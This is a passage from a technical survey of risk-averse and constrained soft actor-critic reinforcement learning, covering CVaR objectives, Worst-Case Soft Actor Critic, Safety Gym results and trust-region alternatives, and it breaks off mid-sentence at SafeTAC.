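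### Whether the policy's own randomness is a risk

An agent that samples its actions adds randomness to its own return. Luo and Delage distinguish two ways to treat this randomness in a nested objective. One applies the risk measure to actions, rewards and next states together. The other, which their algorithm uses, averages over the policy's actions first, so that exploration doesn't count as risk. Their objective also has a deterministic optimal policy, so they expect the policy to become less random as it learns.

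Quantile DSAC's actor loss computes CVaR for each current action and then averages over actions, but the critic's return distribution already includes the randomness of all later actions. Suppose one action in the next state always returns 10, another always returns 0, and the policy picks the bad one 10% of the time. In that state, ignoring entropy, the occasional bad choice lowers the actor's objective from 10 to 9. One step earlier, it lowers the CVaR at α = 0.1 from 10 to 0.

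The appropriate treatment depends on how the agent will act after training. If it keeps sampling its actions, it will still make the mistakes that sampling causes, so the risk estimate should include them. If it switches to its most typical action, as in the test episodes of Duan and colleagues, the CVaR penalises mistakes that it will no longer make. The estimate is still accurate for the training period, which matters if the agent learns on a real machine.

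Automatic temperature tuning makes it harder for the agent to reduce this risk. If the CVaR term pushes the policy towards more predictable actions, the policy's entropy falls below the target, and the temperature β rises until the average entropy recovers. The policy can still act predictably in dangerous states if it acts more randomly elsewhere, but the higher β also makes the entropy bonuses a larger part of the soft return. Moghimi and Ku found that policy randomness can hinder risk-sensitive learning, and their best results in the robot tasks came mostly from a deterministic actor.

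### Why the policy-improvement proof fails for CVaR

Soft actor-critic has a policy-improvement theorem, and Duan and colleagues show that it also holds with a distributional critic as long as the actor maximises the mean. The proof takes three steps:

1. In every state, the new policy maximises the average of Q(s, a) − β log π(a|s), where Q belongs to the old policy.
2. Judged by the old Q, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state.
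3. Substituting this inequality into the Bellman equation again and again shows that the new policy's own Q-values are at least as high as the old ones.

The last step fails for CVaR because, unlike the mean, it does not average over next states. In the earlier lottery at α = 0.5, switching from the gamble to the sure reward raises the CVaR at A but lowers it at the start. A small enough entropy bonus would not change either result, so an actor can improve its objective in one state while worsening it in an earlier one.

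A nested objective can keep the policy improvement guarantee. Luo and Delage's proof relies on monotonicity, and it extends to an entropy bonus if the objective averages the bonus over actions and adds it to the value of the next state before applying the risk measure.

But this version again treats differences in entropy between states as risk. Using separate critics for reward and entropy solves that problem, but training no longer guarantees that the policy improves at every step. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be A or B, with reward values of 0 and 10. A new policy lowers the reward value at A by 1 and raises the entropy value there by 1.5, a local improvement of 0.5. One step earlier, the CVaR of reward at α = 0.5 falls by 1, because it counts only the worse outcome, A. The entropy value is averaged over both states, so it rises by only 0.75, and the combined score falls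 by 0.25.

### The disturbances that maximum-entropy learning resists

Soft actor-critic has a certain robustness even without a tail objective. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that maximum-entropy learning is robust to some disturbances in the rewards and the dynamics. For rewards, a single decision with n actions is enough to show how this works. An adversary knows the policy's probabilities and can reduce the reward of each action a by an amount Δ(a), which may be negative, as long as exp(Δ(a)/β) averages at most 1 over the n actions. Lowering the reward of one action then requires raising the reward of another. The lowest expected reward that the adversary can force is

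E[r] + βH(π) − β log n

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising this worst case is the same as maximising soft actor-critic's objective.

With two actions worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, soft actor-critic picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary's best response makes both actions worth 0.62, so the policy is guaranteed that value. A policy that always picked the better action would be guaranteed only 0.31, because the adversary could concentrate on lowering that action's value. When the adversary disturbs the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee is a lower bound and requires training on a transformed reward.

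The robustness that comes from the entropy term is different from CVaR optimisation. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 5, so soft actor-critic picks each half the time at every temperature, even though their CVaRs at α = 0.5 are 5 and 0. In the entropy result, the adversary changes the rewards attached to actions, and spreading choices across actions limits the damage. CVaR's adversary makes bad outcomes more likely, so the policy avoids actions that can lead to them. A higher temperature protects against larger changes in reward but also makes the policy choose poor actions more often.

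### A wind farm that adjusts its output every minute

*Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi et al., 2026) applies quantile-based soft actor-critic to a 370-megawatt Belgian offshore wind farm. The farm sells its power a day ahead based on a forecast. For every 15-minute period, it then pays or receives an imbalance price for the difference between its actual and promised output. When the grid has too much electricity, this price can be negative, and the farm saves money by reducing its output. But the farm is large enough to affect the price, so if it cuts too much, the price turns positive and it has to pay for the missing power. Bruninx and colleagues call this an overshoot.

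The agent sets a power limit every minute and receives its reward at the end of each 15-minute period. Its critic has 32 quantiles. Bruninx and colleagues trained the agent in a simulator built from real grid and wind data from 2022 and the first half of 2023, then tested it on data from the following six months. Costs are in euros per installed megawatt per period, and a negative cost is revenue.

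| Controller | New limit every 15 minutes | New limit every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price threshold | 2.57 | 1.47 |
| Soft actor-critic | 1.81 | −0.02 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic, mean objective | 1.78 | −0.12 |

Without any control, the cost was 3.22, or about 1,190 euros per period for the whole farm. At the one-minute setting, the worst of the five distributional agents did better than the best ordinary one, but the difference between the two kinds of agents was small compared with the benefit of updating the limit every minute.

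To make the agents risk-averse, Bruninx and colleagues trained them for another 50,000 episodes on CVaR at α = 0.05 or 0.01. Overshoots fell by 16% and 27%, respectively, and the time spent at reduced output fell by 11% and 15%. The average result stayed close to that of the mean objective, at −0.07 and −0.09. The CVaR of the total cost did not change significantly, although CVaR was the training objective.

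Bruninx and colleagues suggest that forecast errors hide the effect. When the farm produces less than it promised and the price is positive, no controller can reduce the loss, because the farm can't produce more than the wind allows. They therefore grouped the test periods by forecast error and by what the price would have been without control. The risk-averse agents slightly reduced the tail cost in two of the groups where control makes a difference and had mixed results in another.

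The fall in overshoots also varied widely between training runs, from almost nothing to 50%, and was largest for agents that had overshot most often before. Bruninx and colleagues compared the risk-averse agents with the original ones, not with agents trained for 50,000 more episodes on the mean objective, so some of the change may come from the extra training. Their actor also applies CVaR to the soft return, so differences in entropy may have affected the measured risk.

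## Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic: a limit on the tail of cost

The methods described so far account for danger in the reward, so an engineer has to decide in advance how much reward to subtract for a collision. An alternative is to record safety costs separately and limit them. Yang and colleagues did this in 2021 with Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which limits the CVaR of cost instead of its mean. They extended the method in a journal paper the following year.

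### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for each step and a limit d to an ordinary decision process. The standard problem is to

maximise E[Z] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where Z is the return and C the cost-return. In robot navigation, c is often 1 for a step in which the robot touches something dangerous and 0 otherwise. A limit of 25 then allows 25 such steps per episode on average. The engineer can choose this number without knowing the scale of the reward.

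### SAC-Lagrangian and the safety weight

SAC-Lagrangian adds the limit to soft actor-critic through a safety weight κ, also known as a Lagrange multiplier:

min over κ ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[Z] − κ(E[C] − d) }

For a fixed weight κ, the agent maximises reward minus κ times cost. The minimisation over κ raises κ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it towards zero while the cost is below the limit.

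The earlier car has an expected return of 12a − 2a² at speed a. Suppose its mean cost is 4a and the limit on that cost is 8. If the cost has weight κ, the best speed is 3 − κ. At κ = 0 the car drives at 3 and its cost is 12, which is above the limit, so κ rises. At κ = 1 it drives at 2 and its cost equals the limit, so κ stops changing. The limit reduces the return from 18 to 16.

The right weight depends on the units of reward and cost, so an adaptive κ is convenient. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* fixes the weight by hand. Suitable values were 20 to 30 for running robots with returns in the thousands, and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation tasks with returns in the tens.

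Ha and colleagues introduced SAC-Lagrangian in 2020, which limits the cost of each step. Yang and colleagues generalise this limit to the cost of a whole episode. The method needs a second critic, which estimates expected cost as the first estimates expected reward.

### Moving the limit to the tail

A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still exceed it in most episodes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent decides twice whether to move. Each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time has a mean cost of 1.8, but it costs 2 in 81% of episodes. The policies with the highest return under this limit have a mean cost of 1.95 and cost 2 in at least 95% of episodes. If the same limit applied to CVaR at α = 0.1, fewer than 10% of episodes could cost 2.

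WCSAC makes this change by replacing the condition E[C] ≤ d with

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

At α = 1, WCSAC reduces to SAC-Lagrangian. The first version used a Gaussian cost critic, and the journal paper added one based on implicit quantile networks (IQN).

For a Gaussian cost-return with mean 20 and standard deviation 10, CVaR is 20 + 10φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. The table compares it with a limit of 25. The last column shows one update of κ with a step size of 0.01.

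| Risk level α | CVaR of cost | Largest mean that meets the limit | Change in κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 17.0 | +0.03 |
| 0.1 | 37.5 | 7.5 | +0.13 |

The same policy is thus acceptable when the limit applies to the mean cost but far too dangerous at α = 0.1. A stricter risk level also lowers the return. If the standard deviation of the car's cost equals its speed, a limit of 8 at α = 0.1 reduces the speed to 1.39 and the return to 12.8.

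### One training step

The agent stores each transition with its cost, as (s, a, r, c, s′). After drawing a batch from the replay buffer, the program makes these updates:

1. The two reward critics train towards the usual soft actor-critic target.
2. The cost critic trains towards c + γC(s′, a′). The Gaussian version uses one network for the mean and another for the variance, and the IQN version learns quantiles.
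3. For each stored state, the program samples an action from the current actor and computes CVaR_α(C), either from the Gaussian formula or by averaging K quantiles from the tail.
4. The actor minimises E[β log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + κ CVaR_α(C(s, a))].
5. The temperature β adjusts as in soft actor-critic.
6. The safety weight κ minimises E[κ(d − CVaR_α(C(s, a)))], so it rises when the average estimated CVaR exceeds the limit.
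7. The target networks move a small distance towards the critics.

A larger κ makes the actor favor actions with a lower cost CVaR. Suppose a fast action has a Q-value of 10 and a cost CVaR of 4, and a slow one has a Q-value of 8 and a cost CVaR of 2. At β = 1, an actor that can assign any probabilities picks the fast action 73% of the time when κ is 0.5 and 12% when κ is 2.

WCSAC includes an entropy bonus in the reward critic's target but not in the cost critic's, and the actor uses only the mean of the soft return. It therefore avoids the problem from the previous section, where entropy bonuses can add false risk to the tail or hide real risk. The policy's randomness still counts towards the cost tail, so Yang and colleagues recommend setting a low minimum entropy for dangerous tasks, or no minimum.

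### A discounted limit, averaged over stored states

An engineer sets the limit for a whole episode without discounting, but the cost critic estimates discounted costs. Yang and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that cost accumulates evenly over the T steps of an episode:

discounted limit = d(1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T)

A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, spread evenly, is 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a constant per-step cost is about 100 times that cost, so the discounted limit is about 2.5.

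Real costs often come in bursts. If a robot spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard, the discounted cost is 22.2 when evaluated at the start of the burst, but only 0.15 when evaluated 500 steps earlier. The same episode could therefore far exceed the limit or easily meet it, depending on the state from which the critic evaluates it.

The choice of state matters because the original problem imposes its limit at the start of the episode, while the update of κ averages over states from the replay buffer. Yang and colleagues argue that this substitution is justified when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as a starting state. They add that the stored data become less outdated as training continues, and that the method works well in practice even when these conditions do not hold.

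This defence is convincing for the mean. A unit of cost counts as 1 in the state where it occurs, 0.99 in the state before and so on, which adds up to about 100. Averaged over 1,000 states, each unit therefore adds about 0.1, or less if it occurs in the first few hundred steps. The burst of 25 adds about 2.5, which matches the conversion. A discounted limit at the start state would work less well, because the burst would be discounted to almost nothing.

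The argument fails for the tail. Suppose nine layouts in ten cause no cost, while the tenth always causes a cost of 200, spread evenly over the episode. Suppose also that the robot can tell from its first observation which kind it faces. The worst tenth of episodes then have a cost of 200 each, eight times the limit. But no uncertainty remains once the robot has seen the layout, so the CVaR at each state equals the mean, which is about 20 in the hard layout and 0 in the others. The average over stored states is 2, below the limit of 2.5, so κ falls.

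This policy would not be safe by the paper's own definition, which requires the CVaR to stay within the limit at every state it visits. The update enforces the limit only on average, so a low CVaR in easy states can offset a CVaR above the limit in dangerous ones.

The substitution can also be too strict. If each step independently costs 1 with probability 0.017, the CVaR of a 1,000-step episode at α = 0.1 is about 24, which meets the limit of 25. The discounted CVaR is about 3.3, well above the corresponding limit of 2.5, because a discounted sum depends mainly on the next few hundred steps, so random variation averages out less. In this case κ keeps rising even though the policy already meets the episode limit.

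Old data add another error because the program resamples the actions from the current policy but takes the states from earlier policies. The average is too high for the current policy if the earlier ones often got stuck in hazards, and too low if the current policy has begun to visit a dangerous area that they avoided. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that old data also make methods designed for fresh data predict the constraint less accurately, and that the trained policies can break their limits.

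### SpyGame

Yang and colleagues designed a small test problem, SpyGame, to compare the two critics. A spy carries out up to 100 missions and chooses a level of boldness a between 0 and 1 for each. Bolder missions gather more information, which is the reward, but leave more traces, which are the cost. The reward is uniform between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a², and the cost is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a.

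In the one-peaked version, every spy completes all 100 missions and the limit on total cost is 25. If the spy chooses the same boldness a on every mission, the total cost is nearly Gaussian, with mean 100a and standard deviation 2.9a. The best value of a is 0.25 under a mean limit and about 0.238 under a CVaR limit at α = 0.1. Switching from the mean limit to the CVaR limit would therefore reduce a perfect agent's expected reward by only about 3%.

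In the two-peaked version, the limit is 15, and a spy whose average reward over the first five missions is 0.15 or less has to retire. Early retirees have very low costs, which creates the second peak.

Both kinds of agent trained for 30,000 steps, and Yang and colleagues tested each final policy on 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, the agents came close to the limit in both versions of the game. In the one-peaked game, both kinds also met the limit at lower α, but they stayed further below it and varied more between runs. The Gaussian agents were more over-cautious. Since a perfect agent would hardly need to change its behaviour in this game, the extra caution must come from estimation and training errors or from the substitutions described above.

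In the two-peaked game, the IQN version met the limit at every α. The Gaussian version met it only for α between 0.7 and 1, and below that range it exceeded the limit by more as α fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian underestimating the tail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also warns that the Gaussian assumption can fail for costs with heavy tails or several peaks.

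This explanation doesn't quite fit the rules of the game. Even a spy who chooses a = 0 on all five missions retires early only 22.5% of the time, and bolder spies do so less often, so the smaller peak is always the low-cost one. A Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation would overestimate CVaR at α = 0.1, which should make the agent too cautious. Errors in the learned mean or variance are a more likely cause than the two peaks alone.

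### A single hazard

In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on StaticEnv, a simulated navigation task with one fixed goal and one fixed hazard. The robot starts each episode at a random position, and each step in the hazard adds 1 to the cost. They set the limit at 15, trained each agent three times for 3 million steps, and tested it on 300 episodes in total.

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
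|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost, but its worst tenth of episodes had two and a half times the cost of the worst tenth for the agent without a limit, and accounted for 99% of its total cost. Each WCSAC agent met its own limit. Only the one trained at α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth below 15, and it also had the lowest return.

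The tail criterion probably doesn't explain the large improvement at α = 0.9. At that level the Gaussian formula adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the mean, so the agent should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian. Each agent had three training runs, so chance could account for much of the difference. The agents at α = 0.9 and 0.5 also ended with CVaRs of 4.6 and 3.6, far below the limit of 15, so they gave up return unnecessarily.

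### The Safety Gym experiments

The journal paper lowered the cost limit for StaticEnv to 8 and added two harder tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots sense nearby objects through distance readings. In PointGoal, a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a two-wheeled car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and wrong buttons. Every unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost.

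Yang and colleagues trained each agent ten times, for 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv and 4.5 million in the other tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99. They tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. The baselines include two on-policy methods that limit mean cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the limit should still hold, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a safety weight. The entries below give the return, the mean cost and the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

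| Agent | StaticEnv, limit 8 | PointGoal, limit 25 | CarButton, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no limit | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| CPO | −0.63 / 9.3 / 14.7 | 21.5 / 43.0 / 50.4 | 3.6 / 80.2 / 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.45 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
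| IQN, α = 1 | 0.46 / 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.64 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the IQN agents met their own limits in all three tasks. In StaticEnv the Gaussian version at α = 0.5 also met its limit, with a higher return than the IQN version. In PointGoal its tail cost was 38.3, above the limit of 25. The IQN version's tail cost there was 22.6, but its return was less than half the Gaussian version's.

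In CarButton, the IQN agent at α = 0.5 was safe mainly because it did very little. Its return was 0.64, only 3% of the unconstrained agent's. No agent in the table had both a cost below 25 and a return above 1.4, so the task may be too hard for all of these methods under that cost limit.

The published tail costs should be read with some caution. For the Gaussian agent at α = 0.5 in PointGoal, a mean of 37.2 and a worst-half average of 38.3 imply that the better half averaged 36.2, so at least 92% of its episodes must have cost more than 25. Yet the paper says that this agent's policies are much less likely to produce unsafe episodes.

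### Why the Gaussian critic's safety weight settled too early

In PointGoal and CarButton, the safety weights of the Gaussian agents quickly settled at small values, and costs then levelled off above the limit. Yang and colleagues infer that the critic's cost estimate had converged below the limit although the true cost was above it.

In the car example, suppose the critic estimates only 60% of the true cost. At a speed of 3, the true cost is 12 but the estimate is 7.2, which is below the limit of 8, so κ falls to zero and the car keeps driving at 3. The update doesn't correct this, because κ depends on the critic's estimate and not on the costs of actual episodes. For this reason, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* updates the weight from the CVaR of recent episode costs.

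The cost estimates in the experiments were probably much too low. At α = 1 in PointGoal, the Gaussian agent's mean cost of 40.4 corresponds to a discounted average of about 4. For κ to stay small, the estimate of this average must have been about 2.5 or lower, which is at least 38% too low. The same calculation for CarButton gives at least 62%. These figures assume that the stored states were about as dangerous as the ones the final policy visited.

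A poor Gaussian fit to the tail can't explain these failures at α = 1, where the standard deviation drops out of the formula, leaving only the estimated mean. A more general cause is that the actor tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates, which mirrors the overestimation of reward described earlier. Soft actor-critic counters that overestimation with a second reward critic, but WCSAC has only one cost critic.

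*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* attributes frequent violations in off-policy methods with a safety weight to such underestimation, and lists WCSAC among the remedies. CVaR adds a margin above the mean, but the margin is zero at α = 1 and shrinks if the critic also underestimates the variance.

This does not explain why the IQN agents did better even at α = 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting. The Huber loss may also help by accident, because it makes the critic overestimate the mean of rare costs, which makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 1. With the Huber threshold of 1 used in the experiments, the learned quantiles average 1.11, because the loss lowers the highest quantiles slightly but raises the many low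 ones by more in total.

In the journal version, if an early underestimate of cost pushes the weight κ close to zero, κ can recover slowly even after the critic improves. The program keeps κ positive by computing it as log(1 + eˣ) and training x. With plain gradient descent, a given violation then changes κ in proportion to (1 − e^(−κ))², so the change is about 170 times smaller at κ = 0.05 than at κ = 1. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the Gaussian version's weight did not update fast enough. The IQN agents' weights instead changed sharply early in training before they settled.

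### Tests by other groups

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested the IQN version at α = 0.5 on modified navigation tasks with 400-step episodes. The cost limit was 10, the same rate per step as 25 over 1,000 steps. Over five training runs, the average cost of the worst half was 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1, both above the limit. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of optimising CVaR directly, and obtained 9.0 and 13.0 with a different formulation of the risk.

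*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested a Gaussian version at α = 0.1 on four simulated running robots with a speed limit. The cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed below 25 in all three training runs for HalfCheetah and Ant, but averaged 34 for Walker2d and 180 for Hopper. Ant kept its cost low but failed at the task, with a return of −683. The tests fixed the safety weight κ at 5, so they assess the critic and the actor but not the update of κ.

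By contrast, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports a return of 2,846 and a mean cost of 10.6 for WCSAC on the Ant task. This difference suggests that WCSAC's results depend heavily on the implementation and settings, and that a poor result from one version is weak evidence against the others.

### Unsafe training and missing proofs

Yang and colleagues state that WCSAC can't ensure safety during training. The agent starts with no knowledge of the costs, and κ rises only after the critic has learned from stored violations. Early in training, their simulated robot sometimes entered the hazard and could not get out. In the 2021 experiments, agents with a lower α caused fewer violations during training but still caused some.

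The limit itself also permits many violations over a long training run. An agent that averaged 25 per episode from the start would accumulate 112,500 unsafe contacts in the 4.5 million steps of the CarButton experiment. That many may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a real car driving near people.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence. They do claim, citing soft actor-critic, that the actor's update is guaranteed to improve the policy as measured by Q − κ CVaR_α(C). That guarantee does not carry over when α is below 1, because its proof fails for CVaR, as the previous section explained.

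The changing safety weight κ also makes convergence harder to prove. Convergence proofs for constrained actor-critic methods usually require the weight to change more slowly than the actor and the critics, so that they can nearly settle before it moves. Yang and colleagues usually give κ the highest learning rate instead, because a slow weight leaves the policy unsafe for longer.

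## What a CVaR limit guarantees, and other ways to enforce one

If training does produce a policy that meets its CVaR limit, a short argument shows how often the policy's cost can exceed that limit.

### From CVaR to a probability

Let C be the cost of an episode, and suppose that CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. If a fraction α or more of all episodes cost more than d, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of costs above d. The average of those costs is the CVaR, so it would be above d too, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore

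if CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, then P(C > d) < α

Under a CVaR limit with d = 25 and α = 0.1, fewer than one episode in ten has a cost above 25. A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding a threshold, so every CVaR limit implies one with the same d and α.

If costs are never negative, the CVaR limit also restricts how often costs can greatly exceed d. For any m ≥ 1, at most a fraction α/m of episodes can cost more than m times d, because a larger fraction would push the CVaR above d even if all other episodes cost nothing. In the example, at most 1% of episodes can cost more than 250.

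The converse is false, because a low probability of exceeding a limit does not guarantee that the CVaR is below it. If 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the probability of exceeding 25 is only 5%, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 500. A limit on the mean gives no useful bound on the probability of exceeding that limit. In Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that decides twice whether to move, the best policies under a mean limit exceeded it in at least 95% of episodes.

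At α = 0.5, a CVaR limit of d guarantees only that fewer than half of all episodes have a cost above d. If 49% of episodes have a cost of 25.5 and the rest have a cost of zero, the CVaR is 24.99, which meets a limit of 25. Yang and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main Safety Gym comparison, so even an agent that met its limit there could have exceeded 25 in almost half of its episodes.

If the cost is Gaussian, a policy exactly at its CVaR limit d exceeds d in only 21% of episodes at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.1. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* uses this relation to choose α. For a policy at the limit to stay within d in 95% of episodes, the CVaR must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which gives α ≈ 0.125. Without the Gaussian assumption, this α guarantees only that fewer than 12.5% of episodes exceed the limit.

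### What each criterion permits

The table applies four criteria to four policies, with a limit of 25 and α = 0.1.

| Cost of episodes | Mean at most 25 | At most 10% above 25 | CVaR at most 25 | Never above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cost 100, the rest 0 | yes (20) | no (20%) | no (100) | no |
| 5% cost 1,000, the rest 0 | no (50) | yes (5%) | no (500) | no |
| 5% cost 40, the rest 0 | yes (2) | yes (5%) | yes (20) | no |
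| All cost 24 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A limit on the mean lets many episodes below the limit offset those above it. A chance constraint ignores how far an episode exceeds the limit. A CVaR limit allows some episodes above the limit if the rest of the tail is low enough to keep the tail's average within it.

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent in a random environment can't be required never to violate a constraint, and suggest chance constraints as the usual substitute. Their chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step, which can still leave a high probability of one over a whole episode. If every step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

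If the only possible harm is a single yes-or-no event, a CVaR limit adds little to a chance constraint, which limits the event's probability. Suppose the cost is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. As long as the collision probability p is below α, the CVaR is p/α, so a limit of 0.5 at α = 0.1 requires p to be at most 5%. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider chance constraints suitable for such events, but not for damage that varies in size.

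### The case for coherent measures in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone reject both average cost and the worst case as measures of risk. A passenger would not be reassured that a car avoids crashing on average, and a car that must never crash could not be driven at all. To choose among the measures in between, they imagine a regulator that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause, and they treat the size of that deposit as the risk.

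They propose six axioms for this deposit. Four are the coherence properties restated for costs, which imply that running two robots together never requires a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits. Under the fifth, if two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum. Under the sixth, two robots with the same cost distribution need the same deposit. CVaR, the mean and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms don't determine α.

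They do exclude VaR, which can require a larger deposit for two robots together than the sum of their separate deposits, as the earlier example of two gambles showed. The case for coherence is stronger here than it was for a single learning agent, because a fleet has separate risks to add up. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) reports that coherent measures have also become prominent in the field.

The argument also assumes that all costs can be expressed in money. It is convincing for repair bills, because savings on one robot can pay for damage to another, but less convincing for injuries, because one robot's good performance does not compensate a person hurt by another.

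### Learning the threshold along with the policy

WCSAC gets its CVaR from a critic. An older approach instead puts the threshold formula for CVaR directly into the Lagrangian:

min over κ ≥ 0 of max over π and y of { E[Z] − κ(y + (1/α) E[(C − y)₊] − d) }

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) develops methods of this kind, which adjust the policy, the threshold y and the safety weight κ together. When the program estimates the bracket from the costs of complete episodes, an over-optimistic critic can't keep κ too low. However, the estimate is noisy, because only episodes whose cost exceeds y contribute to the expectation.

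*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form in an on-policy method, CPPO. CPPO limits the lower tail of the reward rather than a separate cost. It moves this limit as returns change during training, so the limit isn't a fixed safety standard.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) extends the constraint to spectral risk measures. An outer search adjusts the variables that define how the risk measure weights costs, and an inner search finds the best policy for those variables. An engineer can choose how much weight each part of the cost distribution gets, but that choice changes what the constraint guarantees.

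Suppose the limit of 25 applies to half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. If 99% of episodes cost 25.1 and the rest cost nothing, the score is 24.97, so the policy passes although almost every episode exceeds 25. If costs are never negative, the limit also keeps the CVaR at or below 45.5, so fewer than 10% of episodes can cost more than 45.5.

### Trust regions in place of a safety weight

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* presents off-policy TRC, which enforces a CVaR limit without a safety weight. At each update, the method looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet the limit and are close to the current policy. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it only reduces the CVaR.

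The program has to predict the cost of a candidate policy π′ from data that an older policy μ collected. It estimates the mean cost as

J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[(π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) A_C(s, a)]

where J_C(π) is the current policy's mean cost, measured on new data, and the expectation is over stored states and actions. A_C(s, a) is the extra cost of action a compared with the current policy's usual behaviour in state s. The ratio is the usual importance weight. A similar formula predicts the mean squared cost, and the two together give the variance and the Gaussian CVaR.

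These estimates cover the whole episode from its start, so they include differences between easy and hard starting states. WCSAC averages over stored states, which can hide these differences.

The importance weights correct the actions but not the states, which still come from the older policy. The method therefore takes smaller steps when the stored data are more outdated:

D(π, π′) + √(D(μ, π) · D(π, π′)) ≤ δ

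Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The experiments use δ = 0.001. The new policy may differ from the current one by the full 0.001 if the stored data come from the current policy, but only by about 0.00008 if D(μ, π) is 0.01.

The paper also states an upper bound on the error of the CVaR estimate, but the printed proof divides by the CVaR where the algebra requires the sum of two standard deviations. With a mean cost of 20 and both standard deviations equal to 10, that sum is 20, while the CVaR at α = 0.125 is about 36, so the stated bound can be too small. The practical algorithm leaves out this error term because including it would permit only tiny updates.

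In simulated locomotion and navigation, off-policy TRC and its variant with α = 1 had the highest scores and the fewest violations during training. The score was the return divided by one plus the number of violations. WCSAC's agents stood still in two of the tasks, including one with a simulated small wheeled robot called Jackal. Larger batches also made training safer. In a navigation task, raising the batch from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000 but lowered the return from 17.1 to 14.6.

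### SafeTAC and the comparison with WCSAC

Kim, Heo and Oh, in *SafeTAC*, combine a trust region with a different entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic's entropy gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones. SafeTAC uses Tsallis entropy, which for a finite set of actions is

(1 − Σ π(a|s)^q)/(q − 1)

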